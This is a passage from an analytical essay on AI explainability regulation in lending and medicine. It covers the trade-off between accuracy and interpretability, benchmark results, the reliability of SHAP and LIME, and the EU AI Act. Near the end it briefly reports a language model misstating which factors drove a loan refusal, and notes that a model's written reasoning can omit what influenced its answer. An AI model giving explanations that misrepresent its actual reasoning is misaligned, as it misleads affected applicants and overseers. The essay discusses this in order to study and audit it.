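A developer has to satisfy all four requirements, so it cannot use a clear explanation to make up for poor accuracy, or high accuracy to make up for output that nobody can interpret. But "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficient" transparency both depend on the intended use, which leaves room for the kind of balancing that the BIS paper recommends. The Act does not require an interpretable model, so a hospital or bank might be able to use a black-box model if the developer supplied adequate instructions and tools for interpreting its output.

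These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American medical law comes closer to letting explanation replace testing, because it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

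### When disclosure discourages explanation

A regulator might require companies to report how explainable their systems are, expecting the publicity to encourage improvement. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, built an economic model in which this can have the opposite effect. A firm uses an algorithm that may break the rules without the firm's knowledge. It chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at keeping it within the rules, in order to minimise

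C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F.

Here x is the level of explainability and p is the probability that the algorithm complies. C is the cost of changing the algorithm's natural level of explainability, and Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find problems more easily. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct (1 − p), the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit detects the misconduct (η(x)), and the fine (F).

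If explainability does not help the auditors, η stays the same and the threat of an audit always encourages the firm to invest in it. If it does help them, the firm has a reason to hide. At the firm's best choice,

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − η′(x)(1 − p)mF.

The left side is the cost of slightly more explainability. On the right, −Ψₓ is the resulting saving on compliance, and the other term is the increase in the expected fine. If the expected fine increases by more than the firm saves on compliance, the firm makes its algorithm less explainable than it would without regulation.

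Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 20% chance of being audited, and that the fine is £10 million. Explaining its algorithm would save the firm £30,000 in compliance costs but raise the auditors' chance of detecting misconduct from 50% to 80%. The expected fine would rise by £60,000, from £100,000 to £160,000, so the firm would be £30,000 better off keeping the algorithm opaque, even if the explanation cost nothing to produce.

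Mandatory disclosure lets the regulator choose whom to audit according to how explainable their algorithms are. It may audit explainable firms less, since they are more likely to comply, or more, since those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call the second response "regulatory opportunism". In the example, auditing the opaque algorithm has a 5% chance of uncovering misconduct (10% × 50%). If explaining the algorithm reduces the chance of misconduct to 5%, an audit succeeds only 4% of the time (5% × 80%), and the regulator has less reason to audit. If the chance of misconduct falls only to 8%, an audit succeeds 6.4% of the time (8% × 80%). The regulator then has more reason to audit, and firms that expect this have less reason to be explainable.

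In such cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering a minimum standard of explainability, or even no audits. Their argument is theoretical and does not show how often firms behave this way. They also assume that the most accurate algorithms are often the least explainable, which Rudin disputes for data in tables.

The usual practice in bank supervision may give banks less reason to be opaque, because opacity attracts more scrutiny. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that under existing guidelines, a model that nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating if the bank uses it for something important, and a high rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. They find it somewhat ironic that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it.

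### What the public would give up

Regulators could ask the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two medical scenarios, about strokes and kidney transplants, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

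The jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of wrong decisions and the efficiency of public services. Those who favoured explanations thought people could use them to improve their prospects, and staff could use them to find and correct bias. These reasons fit the scenarios. A rejected job applicant can apply again with better qualifications, but a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis.

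*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar preference for accuracy in seven studies with 2,475 participants. People thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or when a system was distributing something scarce. But those were also the conditions in which they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two.

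This is a problem for regulators who demand more explanation as the stakes rise. If the demand reduced accuracy, many people might object to it in the cases where regulators thought it most important. However, the researchers asked participants to assume a trade-off, so the answers don't show how often one exists. Participants were also judging imaginary cases, and someone who had just lost a job because of an unexplained score might answer differently.

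### The lack of a common scale

Explainability is hard to weigh against performance because the two have no common unit. A bank can say that one model is two percentage points more accurate than another, but not that its explanations are two points worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They expect that supervisors will often conclude that a model is explainable only "to a certain extent", and that the acceptable extent will depend on the context and on who is judging.

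The ACPR's levels only partly solve the problem. They rank explanations, but the step from level 1 to level 2 need not be worth as much as the step from level 3 to level 4. Dupont and colleagues admit that any single scale oversimplifies the quality of an explanation, and say that a bank still needs to consider other qualities, such as whether the explanation is accurate, concise and useful to its recipient.

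Their answer is to set the required level separately for each use and recipient, with the agreement of everyone responsible for the algorithm. A bank could then choose the best-performing model that meets the requirement, without deciding how many points of accuracy each level is worth. But if the bank sets the level itself, it can choose one that its preferred model already meets. If a regulator sets it, the regulator would have to explain why a refused borrower needs level 2 and not level 3, and would be making the same trade-off between accuracy and explanation less visibly.

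The BIS paper suggests weighing better performance against "the consequences of insufficient explainability". In principle, regulators can compare the two. Suppose a black box makes 600 fewer mistakes than an interpretable model in 100,000 credit decisions, but the interpretable model's explanations would help applicants and staff find and correct 200 of its mistakes. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the black box is still better by 400, but if the explanations would help people correct 900, the interpretable model is better by 300. A performance test can measure the difference of 600, but only an experiment with applicants and staff could show how many mistakes the explanations would help them correct.

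## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

That gap of 600 mistakes is hypothetical, but the size of the real gap matters to anyone writing a rule. Rudin's mandate would bar many black boxes if interpretable models usually lose almost no accuracy, but would permit most of them if the loss is usually large. In the second case, a stricter rule that banned black boxes anyway would lead to many more wrong decisions. The loss looks very small for predicting who will repay a loan. It is larger for some other data in tables, and reached several percentage points in an experiment on text.

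### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Rudin's argument relies on the Rashomon set being large. If f* is the best model available and ε is the loss someone will tolerate, the set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε.

The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same data often have different outcomes. Let p(x) be the share of people with data x who repay their loans. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule approves an applicant when p(x) is above one half. A model that makes the opposite decision raises the chance of a mistake about that applicant by |2p(x) − 1|. Its overall extra error is the average of this amount over all applicants, counting zero wherever it agrees with the best rule.

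Suppose a model's decisions differ from the best rule's for 10% of applicants, each of whom has a 52% chance of repaying. Refusing them is wrong 52% of the time and approving them is wrong 48% of the time, so the model loses 4 points of accuracy on those applicants, or 0.4 points overall. If the data determined every outcome, the same amount of disagreement would lower overall accuracy by 10 points.

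On a noisy problem, a simple model can do well by getting the clear cases right. A complex model draws finer distinctions, but mostly among borderline applicants, where they add little accuracy. With few records, a complex model may also mistake chance patterns for real ones. This doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be about as accurate as a complex one, so researchers have to test for it on each problem.

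### Models made of curves

Much of the evidence about tables concerns generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has a separate shape curve for each input, which turns the input's value into a number of points, and it adds the points together. If p is the predicted risk of default,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

where b is a starting value and each f is the curve for one input. The logarithm keeps the risk between 0 and 1 whatever the total. An invented curve for the length of a loan might look like this:

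| Length in months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The model's risk curve rises with loan length up to 36 months and then stays flat. An ordinary linear model could not level off, because it adds the same amount for every extra month. Suppose the model starts at −1.5, adds 0.9 for a 48-month loan and 0.8 for a nearly empty account, and subtracts 0.3 for a good credit history. The total is −0.1, which gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 48%. These points are each input's exact contribution to the total, so nobody needs LIME or SHAP to estimate them. If the curve dropped sharply at 47 months, a loan officer could see the drop and ask why.

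A sum of separate curves cannot express every pattern. Longer loans might be riskier for employees but safer for business owners, and no single curve for loan length could fit both groups. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GAM, can therefore include terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as a grid. Each extra curve or grid makes the model harder to understand, so an EBM with hundreds of them would raise the same doubts as a linear formula with 100 terms.

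### What the benchmarks found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven commonly used models, including black boxes, on 20 datasets. They searched extensively for each model's best settings, using 68,500 runs in all, and found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Some of the same researchers had reached that conclusion earlier with five GAMs and six traditional models, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The finding means that a readable model need not predict worse than a black box, although it sometimes may.

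One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also helped to develop IGANN, a GAM that uses neural networks to draw its curves. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), who were not involved in developing IGANN, compared it with other interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They count 16 methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, but four appear in both groups. Their results show which interpretable models are worth trying, but not how much accuracy these models give up, because they tested no black boxes.

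The EBM was best at predicting quantities. It also had a slight lead on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone will default, but most of the other methods were too close to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best on a dataset from characteristics such as its size and how much the two classes overlap. This worked for quantities but not for yes-or-no outcomes. A lender that gave up on interpretable models after one did badly would therefore not have searched properly.

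The search can also take more computing. A method that looks for the smallest accurate decision tree took roughly 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree method. Its trees were about as accurate and had fewer branches.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compare interpretable models with black boxes more directly in *TabArena*. They ran 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, a linear model and 13 black boxes, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The table below shows scores for six of the tasks. The first five rows give AUC, the measure from the X-ray study, so higher is better. The last row gives the typical error in decibels, so lower is better. The final column shows how much smaller the best black box's error was than the EBM's, taking error as 1 − AUC in the first five rows.

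| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best black box | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment by borrowers | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Repayment of home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| German loans | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 4% |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Noise made by an aerofoil | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 | 44% |

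The EBM came within 0.01 of the best black box on all four lending tasks. On the German loans, the records behind the refusal letter described earlier, it scored slightly higher than a random forest (0.782). Scores on those records vary by about 0.02 between test samples, so neither difference means much. Choosing the best of 13 black boxes after seeing the results also slightly overstates their accuracy.

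The linear model did noticeably worse than the EBM on most of these tasks. On credit card default, it was 0.043 behind the best black box, while the EBM was only 0.004 behind. A regulator who compared black boxes only with linear scorecards would greatly overestimate how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

The noise explanation fits the tasks at the two ends of the table. Whether a borrower repays depends on many things that application forms don't record. An aerofoil makes nearly the same sound each time under the same conditions, so a model of that sound can gain a lot by capturing fine detail. The explanation fits the coupon task less well, because people's choices are noisy and yet the EBM was far behind. Perhaps this is because a coupon's appeal depends on combinations of circumstances, such as the time of day and where the driver is going.

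Erickson and colleagues summarise the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. The top model, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569, the EBM 1292 and the linear model 919. RealMLP's lead of 277 points means it should beat the EBM on about 83% of tasks. However, Elo ratings depend only on how often a model wins, so a lead of 0.002 on late payments counts as much as the large lead on aerofoil noise. The EBM's rating is also for an average of several versions with different settings, which would be harder to read than one version. With a single choice of settings, the EBM scored 1236.

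### Foundation models for tables

Foundation models for tables, a newer kind of black box, have since taken the top of the rankings. These are neural networks already trained on a huge number of other datasets. A lender gives the model records of past loans together with a new application, and it makes a prediction without further training. In *TabPFN-3*, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained entirely on artificial data. They report that a single pass beats every other model on TabArena, including models tuned for hours.

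Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the TabArena rankings from June 2026, rates TabPFN-3 at 1673 and the EBM at 1272. With a 401-point lead, TabPFN-3 should beat the EBM on about 91% of tasks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rates the next version higher than TabPFN-3, by about 500 points on one group of TabArena datasets and about 140 on another. Some of TabArena's creators helped develop TabPFN-3, but they publish the benchmark's code and results for others to check.

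So foundation models have made black boxes beat interpretable models more often, but it is less clear that they have widened the accuracy gap much in lending. On TabArena's lending tasks, foundation models available in 2025 were hardly better than the EBM. TabICL scored 0.866 on late payments, against the EBM's 0.865, and 0.788 on credit card default, against 0.784. TabPFN-3 is stronger than those models, but noise in borrowers' behaviour limits how much better any model can get.

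*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a black box built from decision trees. TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting default, and did better on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose when borrowers default. This is good evidence that TabPFN-3 consistently outperforms CatBoost, but not that it outperforms interpretable models by much. On the four lending tasks in the table, CatBoost scored between 0.001 below and 0.008 above the EBM.

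These rankings also depend on how researchers choose the test cases. TabArena tests models on randomly chosen rows, so each model is trained on other people from the same records. But a lender must predict how future applicants will behave, and a hospital may use a model trained on patients elsewhere. *Beyond IID* (2026) tests 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which separate training and test cases by date or by group, such as hospital. Foundation models led on small datasets and on those with random test rows. With up to 100,000 training rows, they remained competitive when the test cases came from a later period. They fell behind older black boxes on grouped data and on very large datasets.

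*Beyond IID* included only one interpretable model among its 11, a linear one, so it doesn't show how an EBM would compare in a new hospital. Billa and colleagues deliberately tested their models on data with a different mix of outcomes from the training data, and the EBM remained among the best interpretable methods at predicting quantities. Neither result shows whether the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes grows or shrinks when conditions change. A lender would need to test both kinds of model on later applicants before relying on a small difference between them.

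### Text and images

A GAM needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as income or age. People would learn very little from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, or for one word out of context. An interpretable model for text therefore has to extract recognisable concepts before it makes a prediction, and that step can lose information.

In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) measured this loss of accuracy on written descriptions of car accidents from an insurance company. The task was to decide whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. The insurer needed decisions based on permitted concepts, such as whether a driver had tried to avoid the crash, and not on a driver's sex or nationality. An expert defined eight concepts, and two outside firms marked them in 2,000 descriptions.

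The researchers modified BERT, a language model from 2018, to score each sentence separately on its similarity to each of the eight concepts. The model kept the highest score for each concept and combined these scores using a set of weights. The expert decided whether each weight was positive or negative, and training could change only its size. A sentence about the insured driver running a red light could therefore count towards liability but never against it.

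The original black box got 68.7% of the accidents right, and the constrained model got 60.8%. On a second dataset, of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.4%. The average loss was 7.3 percentage points.

Only about a third of that loss came from requiring the model to use particular concepts. A version that learned its own concepts, but still read each sentence separately, got 63.3% of the accidents and 80.1% of the beer reviews right. Reading each sentence in isolation seems to account for more of the loss. When the models could use the whole text, the best version with the expert's concepts got 66.3% of the accidents right, and the best version that learned its own got 69.0%, slightly more than the black box. On the beer reviews, the best version with human-labelled concepts got 85.1%, also slightly above the black box.

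However, the versions that read sentences in context were worse at recognising the concepts. On the accident data, the 66.3% version ranked the right concept first 19.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the constrained model that read each sentence separately. The 69.0% version did so 12.3% of the time, about chance for eight concepts, because nobody had specified what its concepts should mean. It might qualify as interpretable under a broad definition, but the insurer could not have used it to show that decisions were based on permitted grounds.

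The task was hard for people too, so 45.9% is better than it may look. The two outside firms agreed on 61.2% of the labels, even when they did not have to mark exactly the same words.

Kenny and Shah also had eight professional claims adjusters each judge eight accident statements, four with the constrained model's help. For those four, the adjusters saw the model's prediction and the sentence that most influenced it. They took 110 seconds per statement with the model and 123 without it, and their confidence averaged 6.5 out of 7 with it and 6.4 without. Five adjusters were faster with the model and three were slower. The group made one mistake in total, which an adjuster made while using the model.

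The 13-second difference is small compared with the uncertainty in such a small group. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between the adjusters who sped up and those who slowed down, but a difference was almost certain because they had grouped people by whether they sped up. The study also compared the model only with no AI, so it cannot show whether adjusters would do better with this model than with the more accurate black box, or whether the highlighted sentence helped them more than the prediction did.

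Language models have improved greatly since BERT, so the 7-point loss is not an estimate for current systems. A newer model might recognise the insurer's concepts more reliably, which would reduce the loss. Kenny and Shah suggest that generative models could also produce the labelled examples, which were a major cost of their method. As with the accident model that learned its own concepts, the accuracy of Rudin's bird image classifier does not show that people can understand the parts it uses.

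### What a one-point gap means

A one-percentage-point gap in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. At the rates Kenny and Shah measured, the constrained model would misjudge about 7,900 more accidents per 100,000 than the black box. Gaps in AUC do not convert as directly, because the number of lending decisions that change depends on where the lender sets its cutoff. A gap of 0.002 means that, out of 100,000 pairs of one person who defaults and one who repays, the weaker model ranks about 200 more pairs in the wrong order.

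The cost of 1,000 extra mistakes also depends on their type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a good customer costs a lender £500 in lost profit and a default costs £5,000. The interpretable model would then cost the lender £500,000 more if all the extra mistakes are refusals, and £5 million more if they are all defaults. The refusals may matter more to applicants than the defaults.

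Two models can be almost equally accurate and still give different results in many cases. In the earlier hospital example, the black box was right 60 more times in 10,000 cases, but switching models would change the result in 740 cases. The hospital would need to know which patients were affected before deciding that the change was minor.

An average across benchmarks can hide how much accuracy interpretable models lose on a particular task. If they lost nothing on nine tasks and ten points on the tenth, the average loss would be only one point. Results also varied by task in TabArena, where the EBM scored 0.748 at identifying good customers, as high as any black box with the same tuning, but only 0.736 at finding faulty software, where the best black box scored 0.776. An organisation can find out how much accuracy it would give up only by testing both kinds of model on its own data. Whether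 the models count as performing equally well will still depend on the margin a regulator allows.

The benchmarks are more useful for deciding whether the company or the regulator should carry the burden of proof. In lending, well-built interpretable models have come so close to black boxes in accuracy that a regulator could reasonably expect a bank to show that its black box is better. On accident reports, the model that kept closest to the insurer's permitted concepts lost enough accuracy that a regulator should measure the loss before requiring a similar model.

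## Whether explanations report what the model does

A lender that uses a black-box model for its accuracy has to explain refusals with a post-hoc method. Rudin argues that such explanations cannot be perfectly faithful to the model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and the lender could use the explanation instead.

Suppose a lender explains its black box with a short rule list that agrees with it on 90% of decisions. Among 10,000 applicants, the list would explain 1,000 decisions wrongly. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box. The lender could find those 1,000 applicants by comparing the two outputs, but it would have no explanation to give them.

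Comparing outputs can't find every mistake in an explanation, because rules that use different inputs can give the same answers. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than two years. In the lender's records, those applicants are all under 25 and everyone else is older. An explanation that the model refuses people under 25 would match all 10,000 decisions, even though the model never uses age. The mistake would show only if a 40-year-old with a new job applied, or if someone reran the model with an applicant's age changed.

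Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the records she has studied, so the explanation "because they are black" could predict the model's output fairly well even if the model didn't use race. She thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted COMPAS scores with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

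An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin describes two heat maps of the same photograph. One shows which areas a network used to determine whether the photograph contained a husky, and the other shows which areas it used to determine whether the photograph contained a flute. The two maps look almost the same, so they don't show why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

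### When a simplification is good enough

*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on checking AI systems, describes a mathematical version of Rudin's argument. In 2025 Shrisha Rao proved that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. Rao also proved that no regulation can guarantee unrestricted capability, simple explanations and low explanation error all at once.

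However, an explanation and the model may disagree only on inputs that never occur. In the essay's example, a model classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation could be right about every patient a clinic will see and wrong only about physically impossible combinations of measurements.

This is a good reply to Rudin, because patients and borrowers need an explanation that is accurate for real cases. But the reply holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose an explanation misdescribes a lender's model for all self-employed applicants and nobody else. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, the explanation is wrong for 100 in every 10,000. If the lender starts advertising to the self-employed and their share grows to 20%, it is wrong for 2,000, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. The essay therefore recommends stating which cases a claim of fidelity covers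 and monitoring whether new cases still fit.

Rudin's argument is also weaker against explanations of single decisions, which don't have to reproduce the whole model. The German borrower's counterfactual was that the decision tree would have approved a loan of 1,382 marks. That was exactly true of the tree, but it didn't show how any other change would have affected the decision.

### Why two methods give different reasons

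Two reasonable explanation methods can also rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk for a low income and 12 for a long loan, and ignores the applicant's postcode. Half of all applicants have low incomes and half want long loans, with no connection between the two. All the people with low incomes, and nobody else, live in one postcode.

An applicant with a low income asks for a long loan. The model gives her 32 points and the average applicant 16, and SHAP divides the 16-point difference among her inputs. To do this, it has to estimate what the model would predict from only some of those inputs. One version fills in the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen applicants. Another uses only applicants who match her on the other inputs.

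| Input | Filled in from anyone | Filled in from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 5 |
| Long loan | 6 | 6 |
| Postcode | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 16 | 16 |

In the last column, her postcode reveals her income, so whichever one SHAP adds first gets 10 points and the other gets none. Each averages 5 points, so the main reason for her high risk changes from income to loan length.

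Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows which inputs the formula uses, but computing it requires running the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a low income in another postcode. The second shows how much each input reveals about the prediction, so it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier proofs that this credit can be large. The CJEU requires credit agencies to describe the procedure "actually applied", and a refusal letter that gave the applicant's postcode as the reason would not do that.

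### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

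In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a similar problem in lending. They built a model to predict default from 32,581 public loan records. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since the researchers averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50.

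The order matters because refusal letters give only a few reasons, and the commentary on Regulation B suggests no more than four. In Pratama and Tseng's study, the top four inputs received 72% of the credit for an average applicant's prediction, so a letter limited to four reasons would have left out the inputs that received the other 28%.

Correlated inputs caused a further problem. SHAP ranked a previous default 16th of 17 inputs, although it was one of the leading inputs in a simpler model. Pratama and Tseng think this is because the loan's grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. A letter that left out the default could describe the model accurately and still mislead an applicant who wanted to know what had counted against her.

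Agreement between explanation methods is some evidence in their favour. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that two ways of computing SHAP, together with LIME, gave similar patterns in the German records for loan length and checking account, the two main reasons in the refusal letter. *XALIGN* treats this as a sign that the explanation is not an artefact of one method, but not as proof that the model has learned a true or causal pattern. The agreement between the two SHAP calculations adds little, because both estimate the same measure of each input's contribution.

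Developers can also aim for agreement between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that they control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could spare a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but someone would still need to check the shared explanation against the model.

### When retraining changes the reasons

A lender that retrains its model on the same data may find that the most important input has changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, a ranking of their importance cannot do all three of the following: be faithful to the model, stay stable under retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order.

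The proof assumes that equally good models can differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Calling the two inputs tied avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete.

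Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If two inputs are fully interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. An explanation can still be faithful to the particular model it describes. If a lender's model relies mainly on income, saying so is accurate, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied mainly on the ratio. But an applicant might reasonably feel that the main reason she was refused was arbitrary.

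The researchers suggest averaging the explanations of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the reversals to under 1%. But the average describes the group of models, so it may not accurately explain a refusal that came from only one of them.

### What SHAP values cannot reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Suppose a model uses only income and gives the average applicant a 50% chance of approval. It gives someone who earns £30,000 a 60% chance, so SHAP attributes 10 percentage points to her income. Her chance might rise or fall if she earned more, but the attribution would be the same either way, because it depends only on her own result and the average.

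Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are "complete" and "linear". Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, such as the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks, have both properties.

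Suppose someone uses only the credits to decide whether raising an input would raise the output. For any rule they might follow,

guaranteed chance of a correct "yes" + guaranteed chance of a correct "no" ≤ 1.

"Guaranteed" means the chance holds for every model under consideration. A coin toss gives a 50% chance for each answer, which already adds up to 1, so no rule based on the credits is guaranteed to do better.

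The theorem applies only when the inputs vary continuously and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The possible models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this last condition. SHAP gives the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on the models people build in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether each method correctly showed if raising an input would raise the model's output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes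 did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Rerunning the model with changed inputs is more reliable. Suppose changing an input by 1% can change the output by at most 1%, and someone wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the input could move the output by 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of detecting such an effect, so five trials would detect it at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten inputs at once, the researchers estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. A lender could answer an applicant's question about her income with a few trials, but questions about many inputs together could require far more computation.

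### Scores against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten common post-hoc methods in April 2026. They gave each method between 1 and 5 points for seven properties in three groups:

- faithfulness, which includes naming only inputs that matter and leaving out only those that don't
- robustness, or whether explanations stay the same when the case changes slightly and resist manipulation
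- complexity, which covers how short and how detailed they are

The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first scores, then revised all of them after reviewing published studies. They gave each property a weight of 1 if a provision of the AI Act requires it, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the requirement is partial. The final score is the average of the three groups, or of two if the provision sets no requirement for complexity.

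For the right to an explanation in Article 86, SHAP scored the maximum 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. Its average of 0.80 was the highest of any method. LIME would average 0.40 by the same calculation.

| Provision | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explaining decisions to people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: transparency and oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
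| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build if-then rules. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input.

SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' results, since an input can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the output. If SHAP had received 3 points instead of 5 for each of the two properties that count towards faithfulness under Article 86, its score would have fallen to 0.67, just below Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that modest changes to the legal weights left the ranking unchanged, but this does not show how errors in the methods' scores would affect it.

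The 4 points for SHAP's stability are also debatable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) measured the robustness of explanations of a neural network and treated scores below 50% as highly unstable. On one dataset, SHAP scored 13.5% and LIME 17.8%, while DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored 85.0%. SHAP may do better on other kinds of models.

A single score for each explanation method may be too simple. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data was and how its values were distributed. A lender would therefore need to test a method on its own model and applicants, even if the method scored well in general.

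Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove compliance with the Act. They also left out interpretable models used directly to make predictions, so their assessment cannot show whether Rudin's alternative would meet Article 86 better than SHAP. A good method also does not protect people from dishonest developers, who can make a biased model's explanations look benign, according to research cited in *TRACE* (2026).

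### Language models that put explanations into words

Pratama and Tseng also had a language model turn their SHAP and LIME results into prose, and they checked one of its explanations in detail. It concerned a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The prediction model put the risk of default at 94%, and the size of the loan contributed most to that estimate.

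The language model's explanation didn't mention the size of the loan. It listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as risk factors, though all three had lowered the predicted risk. Its instructions were to describe only the factors it was given, but Pratama and Tseng suspect that it relied on general assumptions about lending, such as the idea that business ventures are risky.

This was one case, and the language model was small and old by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. But the account was fluent enough to pass a casual review. Pratama and Tseng suggest three automatic checks: that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each has the right direction, and that the most important one appears. Each check would have flagged this account. A lender could run them on every letter and send a standard template whenever a check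 failed.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can influence the answer, because the model draws on it as it writes. The text can still leave out something that affected the answer, and such influences are also hard to identify by looking inside the model. *TRACE* cites evidence that attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each part of a text, do not reliably show which parts were important.

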